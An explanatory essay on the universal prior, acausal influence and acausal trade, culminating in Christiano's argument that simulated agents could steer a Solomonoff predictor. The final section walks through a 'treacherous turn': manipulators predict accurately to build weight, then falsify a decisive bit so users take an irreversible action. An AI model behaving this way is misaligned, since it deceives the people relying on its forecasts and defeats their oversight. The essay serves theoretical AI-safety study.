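# Acausal influence and acausal trade in the malign universal prior argument

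## The universal prior and decisions linked without contact

The universal prior is a mathematical rule for predicting a sequence of symbols. It considers every computer program that could have produced the sequence and gives shorter programs more weight. In 2016 Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment, argued that some of those programs compute whole worlds containing reasoning agents, and that these agents (manipulators, for short) would choose their outputs to sway whoever relies on the prediction. His argument raises the questions of whether agents that are only part of a predictor's hypotheses can steer its predictions and, if so, whether that influence is a kind of bargain with the person who uses the predictor or something imposed on them.

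Both questions rest on Ray Solomonoff's 1964 theory of prediction and on a dispute in decision theory about people who cannot communicate.

### How the prior predicts

Let x be the data so far, a string of zeros and ones. Fix a universal machine U, that is, a computer which can imitate any other computer if it gets the right program. U reads its program bit by bit and prints its output bit by bit, and it cannot erase what it has printed. The universal prior gives x the weight

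M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)), summed over all minimal programs p for which the output of U begins with x,

where ℓ(p) is the length of p in bits. "Minimal" has a technical sense here, which Troiani and Murfet (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals*, spell out: U has read exactly p, and nothing beyond it, at the step where it prints the last bit of x. Without that condition the sum would count the same program over again with every string of idle bits that one could tack on to its end.

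A program's weight, which halves with each extra bit, can be read as the probability of producing that program by flipping a fair coin for each bit. A particular 20-bit program comes up about once in a million tries. M(x) is then the probability that U's output starts with x when its input is fair coin flips, as *On the Existence and Convergence Computable Universal Priors* defines it. The weight depends only on length, so a program that takes longer than the age of the universe to print its first bit has the same weight as a fast one of equal length. This is one reason why programs that compute entire worlds are serious candidates.

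A Solomonoff predictor is an idealised reasoner that forecasts by ordinary conditioning. After seeing a string x, it gives 1 as the next bit the weight M(x1)/M(x), where x1 is x followed by 1. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, a forum post that expands on Christiano's argument, illustrates this with the string 0101, comparing the weights of 01010 and 01011 and then normalising them. Programs that printed something other than 0101 are ruled out, and the rest keep their original relative weights. Normalising is necessary because some programs print x and then stop, or run forever without printing anything more, so M(x0) and M(x1) sum to less than M(x).

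The main reason to want such a predictor is a guarantee that Sterkenburg (2026) derives in a few lines in *Solomonoff induction*. Under log loss, a forecaster's loss on each bit is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to that bit. On any sequence of any length, the Solomonoff predictor's total loss exceeds that of any rival hypothesis in the mixture by at most minus the logarithm of the rival's starting weight. If that weight is 2^(−100), the predictor can fall behind the rival by at most 100 bits of loss in total. The bound limits the sum of the errors, but not where in the sequence they fall or how important the affected bits are.

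No computer can run this predictor, because no general test can distinguish programs that run for a long time before printing from programs that never print. Sterkenburg gives a neater proof that goes back to Hilary Putnam. Given any predictor that a computer could run, we can build a sequence by computing its forecast at each step and then choosing a bit to which it gave a probability of one half or less. This procedure makes the sequence computable, but the predictor never learns it. So a predictor that learns every computable sequence cannot be computable. The Solomonoff predictor is therefore an ideal, and critics of Christiano's argument later used this in their objections.

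### Ten bits

Suppose that after a long run of data, only two groups of programs have significant weight, and both fit the data perfectly. Every program in group A prints 1 next, and every program in group B prints 0.

What matters is the combined weight of each group. Define a group's effective description length as the length that a single program would need in order to weigh as much as the whole group. It can be well below the length of the typical member: 1,024 programs of 110 bits each weigh together as much as one program of 100 bits, because 1,024 is 2 to the tenth power. If A's effective description is d bits shorter than B's, then A's share of the weight, and so the probability of a 1, is

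2^d / (2^d + 1).

A's share is one half when d = 0, two thirds when d = 1, and 1,024/1,025, or about 99.9 per cent, when d = 10. If A's description is instead 10 bits longer, its share is 1/1,025, or about 0.1 per cent. A difference of 10 bits, which is less than the storage two letters take up in ordinary text, therefore almost completely determines the forecast. Only the difference in length matters, so descriptions of 100 and 110 bits give the same forecast as descriptions of 1,000,000 and 1,000,010 bits.

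If A has 99.9 per cent of the weight and the next bit is 0, every program in A is eliminated and B gets all the weight. The predictor loses about 10 bits (the base-2 logarithm of 1,025), which the guarantee allows because B started 10 bits behind. A program that prints a fixed sequence can therefore be wrong only once, but before then it may have dominated the forecast of a bit that somebody acted on.

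### Which machine?

All these lengths depend on the choice of U, and there are infinitely many universal machines. Sterkenburg reports that this choice is widely seen as a main challenge for Solomonoff's theory. The standard answer is the invariance theorem. Any universal machine can imitate any other using a translating program, so switching machines changes the length of a string's shortest description by at most a constant that does not depend on the string.

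The constant can be small even when one of the languages is very inefficient. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* imagines a version of the Python programming language in which one must type every letter ten times. Python's exec command runs any text between quotation marks as a program, so one can type the four letters of the command ten times each and then put an ordinary Python program between the quotation marks. This adds a few dozen characters, however long the program is.

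Adding the same number of bits to every program's length would not change their shares of the probability. But a change of universal machine can shorten some programs relative to others, for example if a very short code on the new machine launches one of the programs in group B. If the change shortens B's effective description by 20 bits and leaves A's unchanged, A's lead of 10 bits becomes a deficit of 10 bits, and the probability of a 1 falls from 99.9 per cent to 0.1 per cent on the same data. Sterkenburg notes that, for a given sequence, the ratio between the probabilities from two machines can be anything.

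Some guarantees hold whichever universal machine one picks. Leike and Hutter, in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), recall that on any deterministic computable sequence, the number of wrong predictions stays below a multiple of the length of the sequence's shortest program. If the data come from a computable random process, the forecasts from any two machines approach the true probabilities with probability one. But these results are about the long run, and they don't determine which of two groups of programs that still fit the data will have more influence on the prediction of the next bit. Averaging over machines doesn't remove the arbitrary choice either. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) shows that a weighted average over all universal machines yields the same class of priors as picking one machine, so the choice moves into the weights. The example above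 is therefore a claim about one particular machine.

### Two copies in separate rooms

Suppose next that the programs in group A contain someone who decides what the next output bit will be, and that she has no way to communicate with the predictor. Whether her decision influences anything outside her own world depends on what counts as influence, and decision theorists disagree about that. The disagreement is easiest to see in a case where both parties are people.

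*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) describes an agent and her perfect psychological twin, who sit in separate rooms and cannot communicate. Each must cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets $1,000,000, and if both defect, each gets $1,000. If only one defects, she gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. Both know that they reason the same way from the same considerations.

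Under causal decision theory (CDT), an agent chooses the act with the best causal consequences. Her act has no effect on the twin's, so she treats the chance that the twin cooperates as a fixed number, p. Cooperating is worth $1,000,000 × p, and defecting is worth $1,000 more whatever p is, so she defects. Her twin reasons the same way, and each gets $1,000.

Under evidential decision theory (EDT), she chooses the act that would be the best news about the outcome. She cooperates because cooperating is evidence that her twin has cooperated too and that she will receive a million dollars, whereas defecting is evidence that she will receive $1,000.

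This works even if the copy is not exact. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) considers an opponent who takes the same action as the agent 90 per cent of the time. At the stakes above, cooperating then has an expected value of $900,000 and defecting $101,000. Under the evidential rule, cooperating is better at any rate of agreement above 50.05 per cent, because the prize is so much larger than the thousand dollars the agent gives up.

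Many decision theorists nevertheless defend defection. They argue that the agent's choice has no effect on the twin's, and that defecting yields an extra $1,000 whatever the twin does. *On Functional Decision Theory*, a reply to Yudkowsky and Soares, also defends taking the extra $1,000 in a related puzzle, in which a predictor has put a million dollars in one box only if she foresaw that the agent would leave behind a second box containing $1,000. The reply grants that people who leave the $1,000 nearly always end up rich, but denies that this makes them rational.

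EDT also has a problem case. Suppose a lesion makes people love smoking and also gives them cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. Under plain EDT, the agent should not smoke, because smoking would be evidence that she has the lesion, even though abstaining would not protect her. (More refined versions of EDT avoid this.) Yudkowsky and Soares distinguish this case from the twin case by the source of the correlation. The twin works out what the agent will decide by carrying out the same reasoning, which a lesion does not do. They compare the twins to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, both adding 6,288 and 1,048. Whoever sees 7,336 on one display knows what the other shows because both depend on the same sum, although no signal has passed between them.

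Shared reasoning seems to be how a choice could matter without causing anything. When an agent settles how a piece of reasoning comes out, she settles it everywhere that reasoning takes place. One can accept this and still agree with causal decision theorists that it gives her no reason to cooperate.

Wei Dai set out updateless decision theory (UDT) in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, a forum post of August 2009. He asks the reader to imagine being a decision algorithm that has access to its own source code, receives its memories and sensory data as input, and must produce an output. McAllister (2011) formalizes the procedure in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*. Before looking at its input, the algorithm calculates the expected utility of implementing each possible mapping from inputs to outputs and picks the best one. It then reads the input and returns the output that the chosen mapping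 prescribes.

For the twins, the updateless theory recommends the same choice as EDT. They have the same algorithm and the same input, so one mapping determines both choices, and the mapping that outputs "cooperate" gets each twin $1,000,000. The two theories differ when the agent learns something before choosing. Suppose a fair coin makes one twin the payer and the other the recipient, and each learns her role. The payer may give up $1,000, and if she does, the recipient gets $1,000,000. Each cares only about her own money. A payer who follows CDT keeps the $1,000. So does a payer who follows EDT, because she already knows she is not the recipient, and paying would be evidence only that she is $1,000 poorer. An updateless agent compares mappings as if the coin had not yet been tossed. The rule "pay if you are the payer" gives her an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining $1,000,000 from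 a twin who follows the same rule, for an average gain of $499,500. She therefore pays, even though she knows she is the payer.

The case resembles counterfactual mugging, a puzzle Vladimir Nesov introduced in 2009, in which the agent would have received the reward only if a coin had landed the other way. According to the *Updateless Decision Theory* wiki page, agents who follow CDT or EDT also refuse to pay in that puzzle when the time comes, although they would have seen the value of agreeing if asked beforehand.

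Acausal influence is the usual term for a difference that one party's choice makes elsewhere, with no causal path between the two places. The agent inside group A may have such influence. The predictor's forecast depends on what the programs print, and what her program prints depends on what she decides. Her deliberation and the predictor's evaluation of her program are one computation, as with the two calculators. Suppose all the deciders in group A reason alike, and group B still prints 0. If those in A also choose 0, the probability of a 1 is zero. If they choose 1, that probability is 99.9 per cent when A's description is 10 bits shorter than B's, and 0.1 per cent when it is 10 bits longer. The twins each gained because the other cooperated, but the Solomonoff predictor only adds up weights, and its forecast would be the same if nobody in group A ever received anything in return.

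## Acausal trade and the standard objections to it

The twins in their separate rooms could count on each other because they ran the same algorithm on the same problem. Acausal trade extends this idea to parties with different goals and perhaps very different minds. Each does something the other wants because it expects the other to do the same, and no message or payment passes between them. Most doubts concern how much each party would have to know about the other.

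### From superrationality to trade

Douglas Hofstadter coined the word superrationality in 1983 for the reasoning that leads the twins to cooperate. Oesterheld, in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (2017), retells Hofstadter's game in simplified form. Twenty people get the same letter and must answer C or D without consulting one another. Answering C adds $2 to everyone else's payoff, and answering D adds $5 to one's own. D pays more whatever the others do, but all twenty get $38 each if they all answer C and only $5 each if they all answer D. Hofstadter argued for C because, as with the twins, if there is one rational answer, all twenty will arrive at it. Davis (1977) and Horgan (1981) had discussed the basic argument before him.

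Gary Drescher later used similar reasoning to build an ethical system he called acausal subjunctive morality. His agents still have to resemble each other, so that each can infer the other's choice from facts about its own. Wei Dai's updateless theory compares whole policies, and forum writers applied that approach to agents who are not alike. LessWrong's wiki article *Acausal trade* describes the result. *Gems from the Wiki* credits Joshua Fox with most of the work on the article, which EA Forum's *Acausal trade* dates to March 2012. On this account, the parties need not share any goals or even know of each other's existence.

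In the wiki article's toy example, one agent, T, can best achieve its goal with plenty of time, and another, S, with plenty of space. Either may end up in a universe that suits the other. If T is in a universe with a lot of space, it can achieve little for itself but a lot for S, and the reverse is true if S is in a universe with a lot of time. Before they know where they will end up, both would do well to adopt a policy of helping the other.

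Acausal trade has three conditions. First, the parties must be able to benefit each other in a way that lets both gain more than they give up, so each must care about what happens somewhere it will never see. People do care about strangers in distant countries, and even about the long dead, as noted on LessWrong. Second, each party must be able to predict the other well enough. Third, each must act because the other's action depends on its own.

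### Paying 1 to give 3

Suppose that Ann can pay 1 to give Bo 3, and that Bo can do the same for Ann. Neither ever learns what the other did. Let p₁ be the probability that Bo gives if Ann gives, and p₀ the probability that he gives if she does not. Her expected payoffs are

giving: 3p₁ − 1
keeping: 3p₀

so giving is better only when 3(p₁ − p₀) is more than 1, or in other words when her giving raises the probability of his by more than one third. Call 3(p₁ − p₀) the reciprocity term. It is the part of Ann's payoff that comes from the dependence of Bo's act on hers.

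If p₁ is 0.9 and p₀ is 0.1, giving is worth 1.7 and keeping is worth 0.3. But if Bo gives nine times out of ten whatever Ann does, giving is still worth 1.7 and keeping is worth 2.7. In both cases Ann will probably receive a gift if she gives, but only in the first does she have a reason to give. Bo's choice may also depend on Ann's too weakly to give her a reason. If p₁ is 0.5 and p₀ is 0.2, giving is worth 0.5 and keeping is worth 0.6.

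*Who's afraid of acausal trades*, a 2026 forum post, defends acausal trades as ordinary trades in which the information is unusually indirect. In one example, a student of history finds evidence of a civilisation that rewarded people for leaving apples in particular places. She concludes that a descendant of that civilisation probably survives and would send fifty dollars to her favourite charity if she left an apple. A commenter replied that the descendant in this story checks for the apple, so the apple causes the donation. Without that check, the student would get the donation whether or not she left an apple, unless what the descendant expects her to do somehow depends on what she actually does.

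Under CDT, p₁ and p₀ are equal and Ann never gives. Under EDT and UDT they can differ, either because Ann and Bo reason alike, as the twins do, or because one predicts the other. Suppose Bo gives exactly when he predicts that Ann will, and his predictions are right with probability a, whatever she does. Then p₁ is a and p₀ is 1 − a, and Ann should give if a is above two thirds. If she isn't sure that Bo exists, she has to multiply the difference between p₁ and p₀ by the probability that he exists. If Bo's predictions are 90 per cent accurate, she should give only if he is at least 42 per cent likely to exist.

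A more valuable gift would lower these thresholds. If giving up 1 unit provided a benefit of 1,000, the gift would need to raise the probability of a return by only 0.001 for the giver to break even. Defenders of acausal trade often rely on such large benefits to make up for poor information.

### Too many strangers

In his series of forum posts *Acausal trade* (2017), Stuart Armstrong stresses that such parties could know very little about each other. An agent in another universe may have statistics about how often life evolves, and may have run some simulations, but it has no information about any particular person here. Someone with unusual goals therefore cannot tell potential partners that she exists and that they should trade with her more. She can expect little from them, so it may be rational for her to give nothing. Armstrong concludes that if all agents are unusual enough and their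 goals differ enough, there may be no acausal trade.

A commenter on *Who's afraid of acausal trades* argues that computing power won't solve this, because there are far more possible partners than atoms in the visible universe, too many for even a superintelligence to model their specific decisions. Perhaps one civilisation in 10^100 cares about apples in particular places, and half of those might not want an apple there. Another commenter compares the problem to Pascal's wager, which ignores all the gods who might punish belief in their rivals. In the example above, suppose Bo gives Ann 3 only if she gives, and an equally probable Cy gives her 3 only if she does not. Their contributions to the reciprocity term cancel, so Ann should keep her 1.

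The usual reply is that Ann doesn't have to identify anyone. She can spread her effort over kinds of partners according to how probable they are, an approach proposed on LessWrong. Opposite demands cancel only if they are equally likely, and often they are not. Humans can infer from their own case that others have similar needs, and greater intelligence is useful for so many goals that superintelligences may be fairly common. Oesterheld looks to evolutionary psychology and the study of cultural evolution for evidence about what distant agents value, though he claims only that they provide weak evidence.

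I think of common wants such as survival as the easy part of that reply.

It does not help an agent whose goals are rare. Even if an agent correctly guesses what a stranger wants, the guess does not show whether the stranger's conduct depends on the agent's, which is what the reciprocity term measures.

### Agreeing without talking

When Ann and Bo can each pay exactly 1 or nothing, only one bargain is available. Now suppose they can pay any amount up to 1, and the recipient still gets three times what the giver pays. If both pay 1, each gains 2. If Bo pays 1 and Ann only 0.4, she gains 2.6 and he gains 0.2, which is still better for him than no trade. So Ann has a motive to commit, before she thinks about Bo at all, to paying 0.4, and only if he pays 1. If Bo predicts this, his best response is to accept. But Bo has the same motive, and if both make this commitment, neither meets the other's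 condition and both get nothing. Ann and Bo can't negotiate, so they can't back down step by step as people bargaining in person could.

Oesterheld shows that the difficulty arises even if nobody tries to grab more. Three players who cannot communicate own some cake:

| Player | Owns | Value of a strawberry cake | Value of a vanilla cake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 strawberry, 1 vanilla | 1 | 2 |
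| 2 | 3 vanilla | 4 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 strawberry | 1 | 1 |

If they all keep what they have, players 1, 2 and 3 get payoffs of 3, 3 and 1. Suppose player 3 sends her strawberry cake to player 2, who sends one vanilla cake to player 1 and two to player 3. The payoffs rise to 5, 4 and 2. If player 1 also sends her strawberry cake to player 2, the payoffs become 4, 8 and 2. Both plans leave everyone better off than no trade, but player 1 prefers the first and player 2 the second. There are infinitely many other plans, since the players can cut the cakes.

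Agents may also disagree about what makes a plan fair. Another post in Armstrong's *Acausal trade* series compares several rules. Agents who imagine negotiating before anyone knows who will exist reach different terms from agents who consider only those who do exist, and some may refuse any deal that leaves them worse off than no trade. Each disagreement removes potential partners. The remaining agents then have less to gain, so they may contribute less too.

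Oesterheld answers the worry about grabbing with a story about a player called Dennis, who would do best if everyone followed the rule "cooperate, unless your name is Dennis". Adopting the rule himself won't make others follow it, because they have no reason to favour him. His reasoning is evidence only that another player, Dana, will make an exception for herself. Likewise, if Ann and Bo think alike, Ann's decision to commit first is evidence that Bo will do so too, and then she gets nothing. This is a good reply for parties in similar positions, but it is weaker if one is much more powerful or has much less to lose, because the two then have different reasons to consider.

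For unequal parties, Oesterheld proposes that everyone maximise the same weighted sum of all the parties' utilities. A theorem that goes back to John Harsanyi supports this by showing that a compromise must take the form of such a sum if it never ranks one option below another that no party likes better. But the theorem does not determine the weights. Equal weights mean little, since multiplying all of one person's utilities by 100 leaves her preferences unchanged but makes her count a hundred times as much. Rescaling everyone's utilities to run from 0 to 1 avoids this, but a millionaire who compromised with a beggar on those terms would devote half her resources to his wishes and get little back. Oesterheld would rather choose weights that give everyone the same gain, though he admits that this requirement is still underspecified. In the cake game, once the players know who owns what, no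 choice of weights reliably makes all three better off. He resorts to rules of thumb, such as using a resource for whichever goals have most at stake. The bargaining objection therefore remains serious wherever the parties' positions differ.

### Predicting a predictor

Suppose Bo gives only if he predicts that Ann will give, and Ann gives only if she predicts that Bo will. If each predicts the other by simulation, Bo's simulated Ann has to simulate Bo, who has to simulate Ann again, and the calculation never ends. A faster computer doesn't help, because every simulation contains another complete one.

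The regress does not arise for exact copies, since each can treat the reasoning as a single calculation with one result. Agents that are not exact copies need another method. Game theorists study program equilibrium, in which the players are programs that can read each other's code. One such program gives if the other's code is identical to its own and otherwise keeps. It never simulates anything, but a single extra space in the other program prevents cooperation. A more robust program gives with probability one tenth, and otherwise simulates the other program and copies what it does. When two of these meet, the chain of simulations ends after ten steps on average. It always ends with a program that gives, and every program above it copies that choice, so both players give.

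Andrew Critch, an AI researcher who has proved theorems about acausal agreements, prefers proofs to simulations and recommends a short result called Payor's lemma. Let x be the statement "Ann and Bo both give", and call the statement "if x is provable, then x is true" the link. Ann and Bo each follow the rule "give if you can prove the link". The argument runs as follows.

1. If x is true, the link is true too, because a conditional with a true conclusion is true. So a proof of x can always be turned into a proof of the link.
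2. If the link is provable, both parties give, because that is their rule. So x is true.
3. Together, these steps show that if x is provable, x is true. But that is the link itself, which is now proved.
4. Both parties' rules therefore tell them to give.

Neither party has to simulate the other, and the argument ends after a few lines. But each party must know the other's rule, and both rules must refer to the same bargain. Two programs that can read each other's code easily meet the first requirement, whereas someone in another universe has to guess the rule and can only assign a probability to that guess. Proofs and program equilibria therefore answer the regress objection but not the modelling and bargaining objections.

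### Payment that nobody can check

Ann will never find out whether Bo paid. Neither can take the other to court, damage the other's reputation or refuse to deal with them next time. It seems that each should keep their own 1 and let the other pay.

The reply on LessWrong is that a sufficiently good predictor foresees this too. If Ann is the kind of agent who backs out at the last moment, Bo predicts this and doesn't pay. Cheating is profitable only against someone who predicts badly, which in the example above means being right less than two thirds of the time. On this view, the lack of verification is not a separate problem, but the trade depends entirely on accurate prediction.

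Some kinds of checking would even undermine cooperation. Oesterheld adds to Hofstadter's game a postal worker who can forecast the players' answers almost perfectly. As each player comes to post her card, the worker tells her that 18 of the other 19 will defect. Her own answer is now hardly any evidence about theirs, so she switches to defecting, and so do the others who hear similar news. She would have the same reason to switch if told that all the others would cooperate. Oesterheld's remedy is to choose a policy before hearing the news and keep to it, as an updateless agent would.

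Armstrong found a way to use the lack of verification to break a trade. In *Acausal trade barriers*, an AI called Clippy values paperclips and another called Stapley values staples. Each can make either ten of the items the other values or one of its own. They are otherwise identical, so both cooperate, and each gets ten of what it wants instead of one. Armstrong then changes Clippy's goal to the number of paperclips minus the number Clippy would expect to exist if nobody had ever switched it on. Stapley can't tell whether Clippy exists and would make ten paperclips either way, so cooperation is now worth 10 − 10 = 0 to Clippy. If both defect, Clippy makes one paperclip that would not otherwise exist, and gets 1. With the same change to Stapley's goal, both defect.

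A commenter objected that rewriting the payoffs can produce any result. That is true, and the example does not show that agents with ordinary goals would defect. But it does show that the trade depends on Clippy valuing paperclips that Stapley would have made without the trade. Armstrong later noted, in *“Fully” acausal trade* (2019), that his method works if the other party is in another universe but fails if it is in the next room, where the two will interact after deciding.

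### Trading with a whole population

Oesterheld's larger proposal is to cooperate with other agents in general instead of looking for individual partners. If the universe is big enough, it contains many agents who reason about cooperation roughly as we do, so a person who decides to help other agents' values gets evidence that many of these agents will do the same. Nguyen, Aldred and Wasil, in *Cooperating with aliens and (distant) AGIs*, use a later name for this, evidential cooperation in large worlds.

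Our correlation with any one agent can be tiny. Oesterheld supposes that 99.99 per cent of agents do not correlate with us, and that our cooperating raises the probability that each of the others cooperates by 1 percentage point. If there are a billion of these others, we can expect 10 million more of them to cooperate when we do.

Whether this large number helps Ann depends on what she cares about. Suppose she cares only about what she herself receives, and each agent who gives 1 causes a randomly chosen member of the billion to receive 3. Her giving produces 10 million extra gifts, but each has only a one-in-a-billion chance of going to her, so she expects 0.03 in return for her 1. Now suppose she wants to reduce suffering wherever it occurs. A billion agents share this goal, another billion want there to be more art, and each can give up 1 unit of its own goal to produce 3 units of the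 other. With the same 1 per cent effect, 10 million more art lovers add 30 million units to the reduction of suffering, while 10 million more of Ann's allies each take 1 unit away from it. Her goal gains about 20 million units in return for the 1 she gives up. Large numbers can therefore make up for weak correlations when people's goals extend across the universe, but they help much less when people want something only for themselves.

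This scheme also doesn't require particular parties to repay each other. Ann can help agents who are unable to help her, because her decision correlates with those of others who can. She doesn't need to exclude free riders, as long as enough agents correlate with her. The reciprocity term remains, but it is summed over a population. If Ann's giving made nobody else more likely to give, she would have no reason of this kind to do it. The 1 per cent figure is an assumption, and Oesterheld grants that it is difficult to say in general how the decisions of different agents correlate.

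Critch's version, which he calls acausal normalcy, relies even less on individual bargains. He thinks a civilisation should ask what distant civilisations in general would value or tolerate, and he compares this to what moral philosophers already do. His main candidate for a shared norm is respect for boundaries, such as getting someone's consent before entering their home or, on a larger scale, before sending copies of oneself into their part of the universe. A norm that almost everyone can work out requires much less modelling than a contract with one stranger, and it gives the parties an obvious point on which to agree. Critch does not argue at length that respect for boundaries would be such a norm, and he doubts that AI systems would automatically discover and obey such norms. A civilisation tempted to break one would still have to estimate how much its own restraint raises the chance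 of restraint elsewhere, and Critch gives no such estimate.

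## 2016: Christiano's argument that simulated agents could steer predictions

In his 2016 blog post *What does the universal prior actually look like?*, Christiano argues that if people used the universal prior to make an important decision, manipulators would probably control the largest part of its weight. Forum writers call the prior "malign" for this reason. The manipulators don't have to offer anyone anything, whereas Ann had a reason to give only because Bo's giving depended on hers.

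The forum post *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* describes a case in which this could matter. Some users want to know what a person in a sealed room will say after thinking for a year, without waiting for her to finish. They give a predictor sensor data and ask it to forecast the bits she will eventually produce. Suppose one of those bits is 1 if she recommends building a certain machine and 0 if she advises against it. She would answer 0, but the users will act on the forecast.

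### From a short program to a false forecast

The users hope the predictor will rely on the intended program, which computes our physics and then reads the right sensor. Christiano's example of a sensor was a camera in 2020. Even if the laws of physics are simple, the program still has to locate Earth and one particular camera on it, and encode how that camera moves and turns light into bits. This makes the intended program fairly long, so a shorter program could print the same bits.

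Christiano's rival program simulates a universe that is easy to describe, running its simple laws for a very long time. He expects that computers with only two to four internal states can produce universes rich enough for life. If life appears anywhere, it will probably spread, and agents with goals will eventually control most of the universe. The program doesn't have to describe these agents, because the laws produce them.

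The program needs an output channel, a rule for reading its output bits off the universe it computes. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* gives examples from the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a simple rule. The program might sample one cell at a fixed frequency, check whether a pattern is present in a region, or report whether the total number of cells is odd or even.

Suppose the inhabitants come to understand their physics completely, as Christiano thinks humans are likely to do within a billion years. They then know that a short program computes their universe, so the universe has weight in the universal prior. They can work out the simplest ways to extract bits from it. In a grid that began with a single live cell, for instance, one of the simplest would be to read that cell's location. They can't see which of these channels the program uses, but they can write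 the same message on many of them at once, using only a small part of their universe.

The manipulators must then choose which sequence to write. The predictor discards any program that gets a bit wrong, so they need a sequence that someone feeds to a predictor before an important decision. Aiming only at such sequences gives them an advantage called the anthropic update. Suppose, with invented figures, that a universe like ours contains 2^60 sensors, of which 2^20 feed important decisions. An intended program needs about 60 bits to specify its sensor. Manipulators who choose at random among the important sensors hit the right one with probability 2^(−20), a penalty of only 20 bits. They can improve their odds further by ignoring users whose version of the prior makes the manipulators' universe complicated, since the manipulators would have little weight in that prior anyway.

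Christiano made the point more generally. A forecaster gets the lowest possible log loss, averaged over all the important uses of the prior, by assigning each sequence a probability equal to its frequency in those uses. Manipulators who imitate those frequencies therefore gain weight, on average, relative to the rest of the mixture as data come in. The argument doesn't establish how much weight they start with, which critics later debated in detail.

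In the sealed-room case, the manipulators print exactly what the sensor shows until the decisive bit, where they print 1 instead of 0. If by then they outweigh the intended program by 10 bits, the predictor assigns a 99.9 per cent probability to 1 and the users build the machine. Christiano called the manipulators' switch the treacherous turn. He expected that some civilisations would never make it and would keep predicting accurately.

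The argument needs only a lower limit on the probability that a distant civilisation tries to influence the prior, even though nobody can predict what it will do. A program that computes a universe can include arbitrary bits that determine the outcomes of chance events, so programs with the same physical laws can produce many different histories. If the inhabitants try to influence the prior in one history out of a thousand, those histories together have about a thousandth of the weight of the whole set, a reduction of only about 10 bits.

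### The same story from the inside

About five years later, Christiano conceded that his post had been unclear and retold the argument as a story about our descendants, which he warned was not very realistic. In the story, humans spread through the universe and discover that a Turing machine (a simple mathematical model of a computer) with 22 internal states can compute all of physics. They have also simulated astronomical numbers of other civilisations, and they know that perhaps one in a million of these uses Turing machines to define a universal prior. They see nothing deep about Turing machines, so their universe looks to them like something that would come out of another civilisation's definition of the prior.

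In Christiano's scenario, our descendants care a great deal about their own world, but they also consider that they might exist mainly in the imagination of someone in a more important universe who is thinking about Solomonoff's theory. They devote a tiny fraction of their resources to this possibility, and that fraction still amounts to a billion billion years of work.

They first study which users' civilisations define a prior that favours this universe, what decisions those civilisations face, and how they connect their predictors to sensors. They then look for output channels they can still control. Most channels will have printed many bits before anyone could interfere, but some print only under conditions that never occur naturally, and others start extremely late. They choose their sequences by sampling civilisations at random, with more weight on those whose priors favour this universe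 and whose decisions they would most like to change. Finally, they write out the sequences by running extreme high-energy experiments, building huge structures or setting up vast numbers of cameras.

The manipulators never learn whether their attempts to steer predictions worked. Ann never learned what Bo did either, but she had to worry that he would cheat. The manipulators don't have to worry about cheating, because nobody has promised them anything.

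In Christiano's story, the simulated agents could also save resources by letting chance decide, early in their history, whether to try to steer predictions, with a 1 per cent probability of going ahead. This cuts the resources they expect to use by a factor of 100 and reduces their weight in the prior by about 7 bits. A critic objected that randomising reduces the expected benefit by the same factor, just as paying $1 for a 1 per cent chance of getting a pair of shoes is no better a deal than paying $100 for the shoes.

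Christiano replied that the manipulators' influence on the forecast isn't proportional to their weight. If they outweigh the intended program by 1,000 to 1, they control 99.9 per cent of the forecast, and halving their weight reduces this only to 99.8 per cent. With a lead of a million to one, even the 1 per cent policy would leave them 10,000 to 1 ahead. This is a good reply if the manipulators have a large lead, but randomising removes most of their influence if they are level with the intended program or behind it.

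### Accuracy as an expense

Before the decisive bit, the manipulators give the users only correct forecasts. One might see this as a trade in which the users receive the forecasts first and later give up control of a decision in return.

However, the users gain nothing from the manipulators' accurate predictions, because the intended program prints the same bits up to that point. Bo, by contrast, gains 3 from Ann's gift. In some cases, there may be no other program of comparable weight that predicts well, and then the users would benefit from the manipulators' work. But the manipulators predict accurately only because a single wrong bit would remove their program from the forecast, and they would do so whether or not it helped the users.

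Accuracy is therefore a burden the manipulators accept to preserve their weight until they can use it. In Christiano's description, they then give up some of that weight to gain influence. If they all lie at the decisive bit, they lose all of it at once.

The manipulators could also use up their lead gradually. Suppose they are 10 bits ahead, and at each of a series of decisions, programs with half of their remaining weight print a false answer while the rest print the true one. At the first decision, the false answer gets a probability of about 50 per cent. When the true bit arrives, the manipulators lose half of their weight and their lead falls to 9 bits. After ten such lies they are level with the intended program. If every decision is minor, they can do only limited harm, consistent with the predictor's general guarantee about its total loss. But that guarantee helps little if one decision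 is irreversible, because the manipulators can wait and lie on that one.

### Influence beside trade

| Condition | Acausal trade | Influence on the prior |
|---|---|---|
| Who must want something done elsewhere? | Both parties | The manipulators |
| Who must model whom? | Each party models the other | The manipulators model the users |
| Who must agree? | Both parties | Nobody but the manipulators |
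| Who gets something in return? | Both parties | Nobody |

The users in the sealed-room case only want a good forecast. They may have no interest in other universes and no idea that the manipulators exist. The manipulators don't need to bargain with them, although rival groups of manipulators might have to bargain with one another. Armstrong's agent with unusual goals could expect little from acausal trade because possible partners didn't know what she wanted, but this would not hinder her as a manipulator. The manipulators still face a modelling problem, and it is harder than Ann's because they have to reproduce a stranger's sensor data bit for bit, while Ann had to estimate whether Bo would give.

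Ann should give if 3(p₁ − p₀) is more than 1. The corresponding rule for a manipulator is to act if

shift in the forecast × stake > cost.

The shift is how much the manipulators' choice changes the probability of a 1. The stake is how much more they would value a forecast that gives a 1 a probability of 100% than one that gives it 0%, discounted for the chance that no such users exist. The cost is what they give up in their own universe. Suppose the machine is worth 1,000 units to them, they give up 1 unit to do the work, and the probability that the users build the machine equals the forecast. If the manipulators have a lead of 10 bits, they shift the forecast by 0.999 and can expect 999 units in return for the 1 they give up. If they are 10 bits behind, they shift it by only 1/1,025, which is worth slightly less than 1 unit, so the work is not worthwhile.

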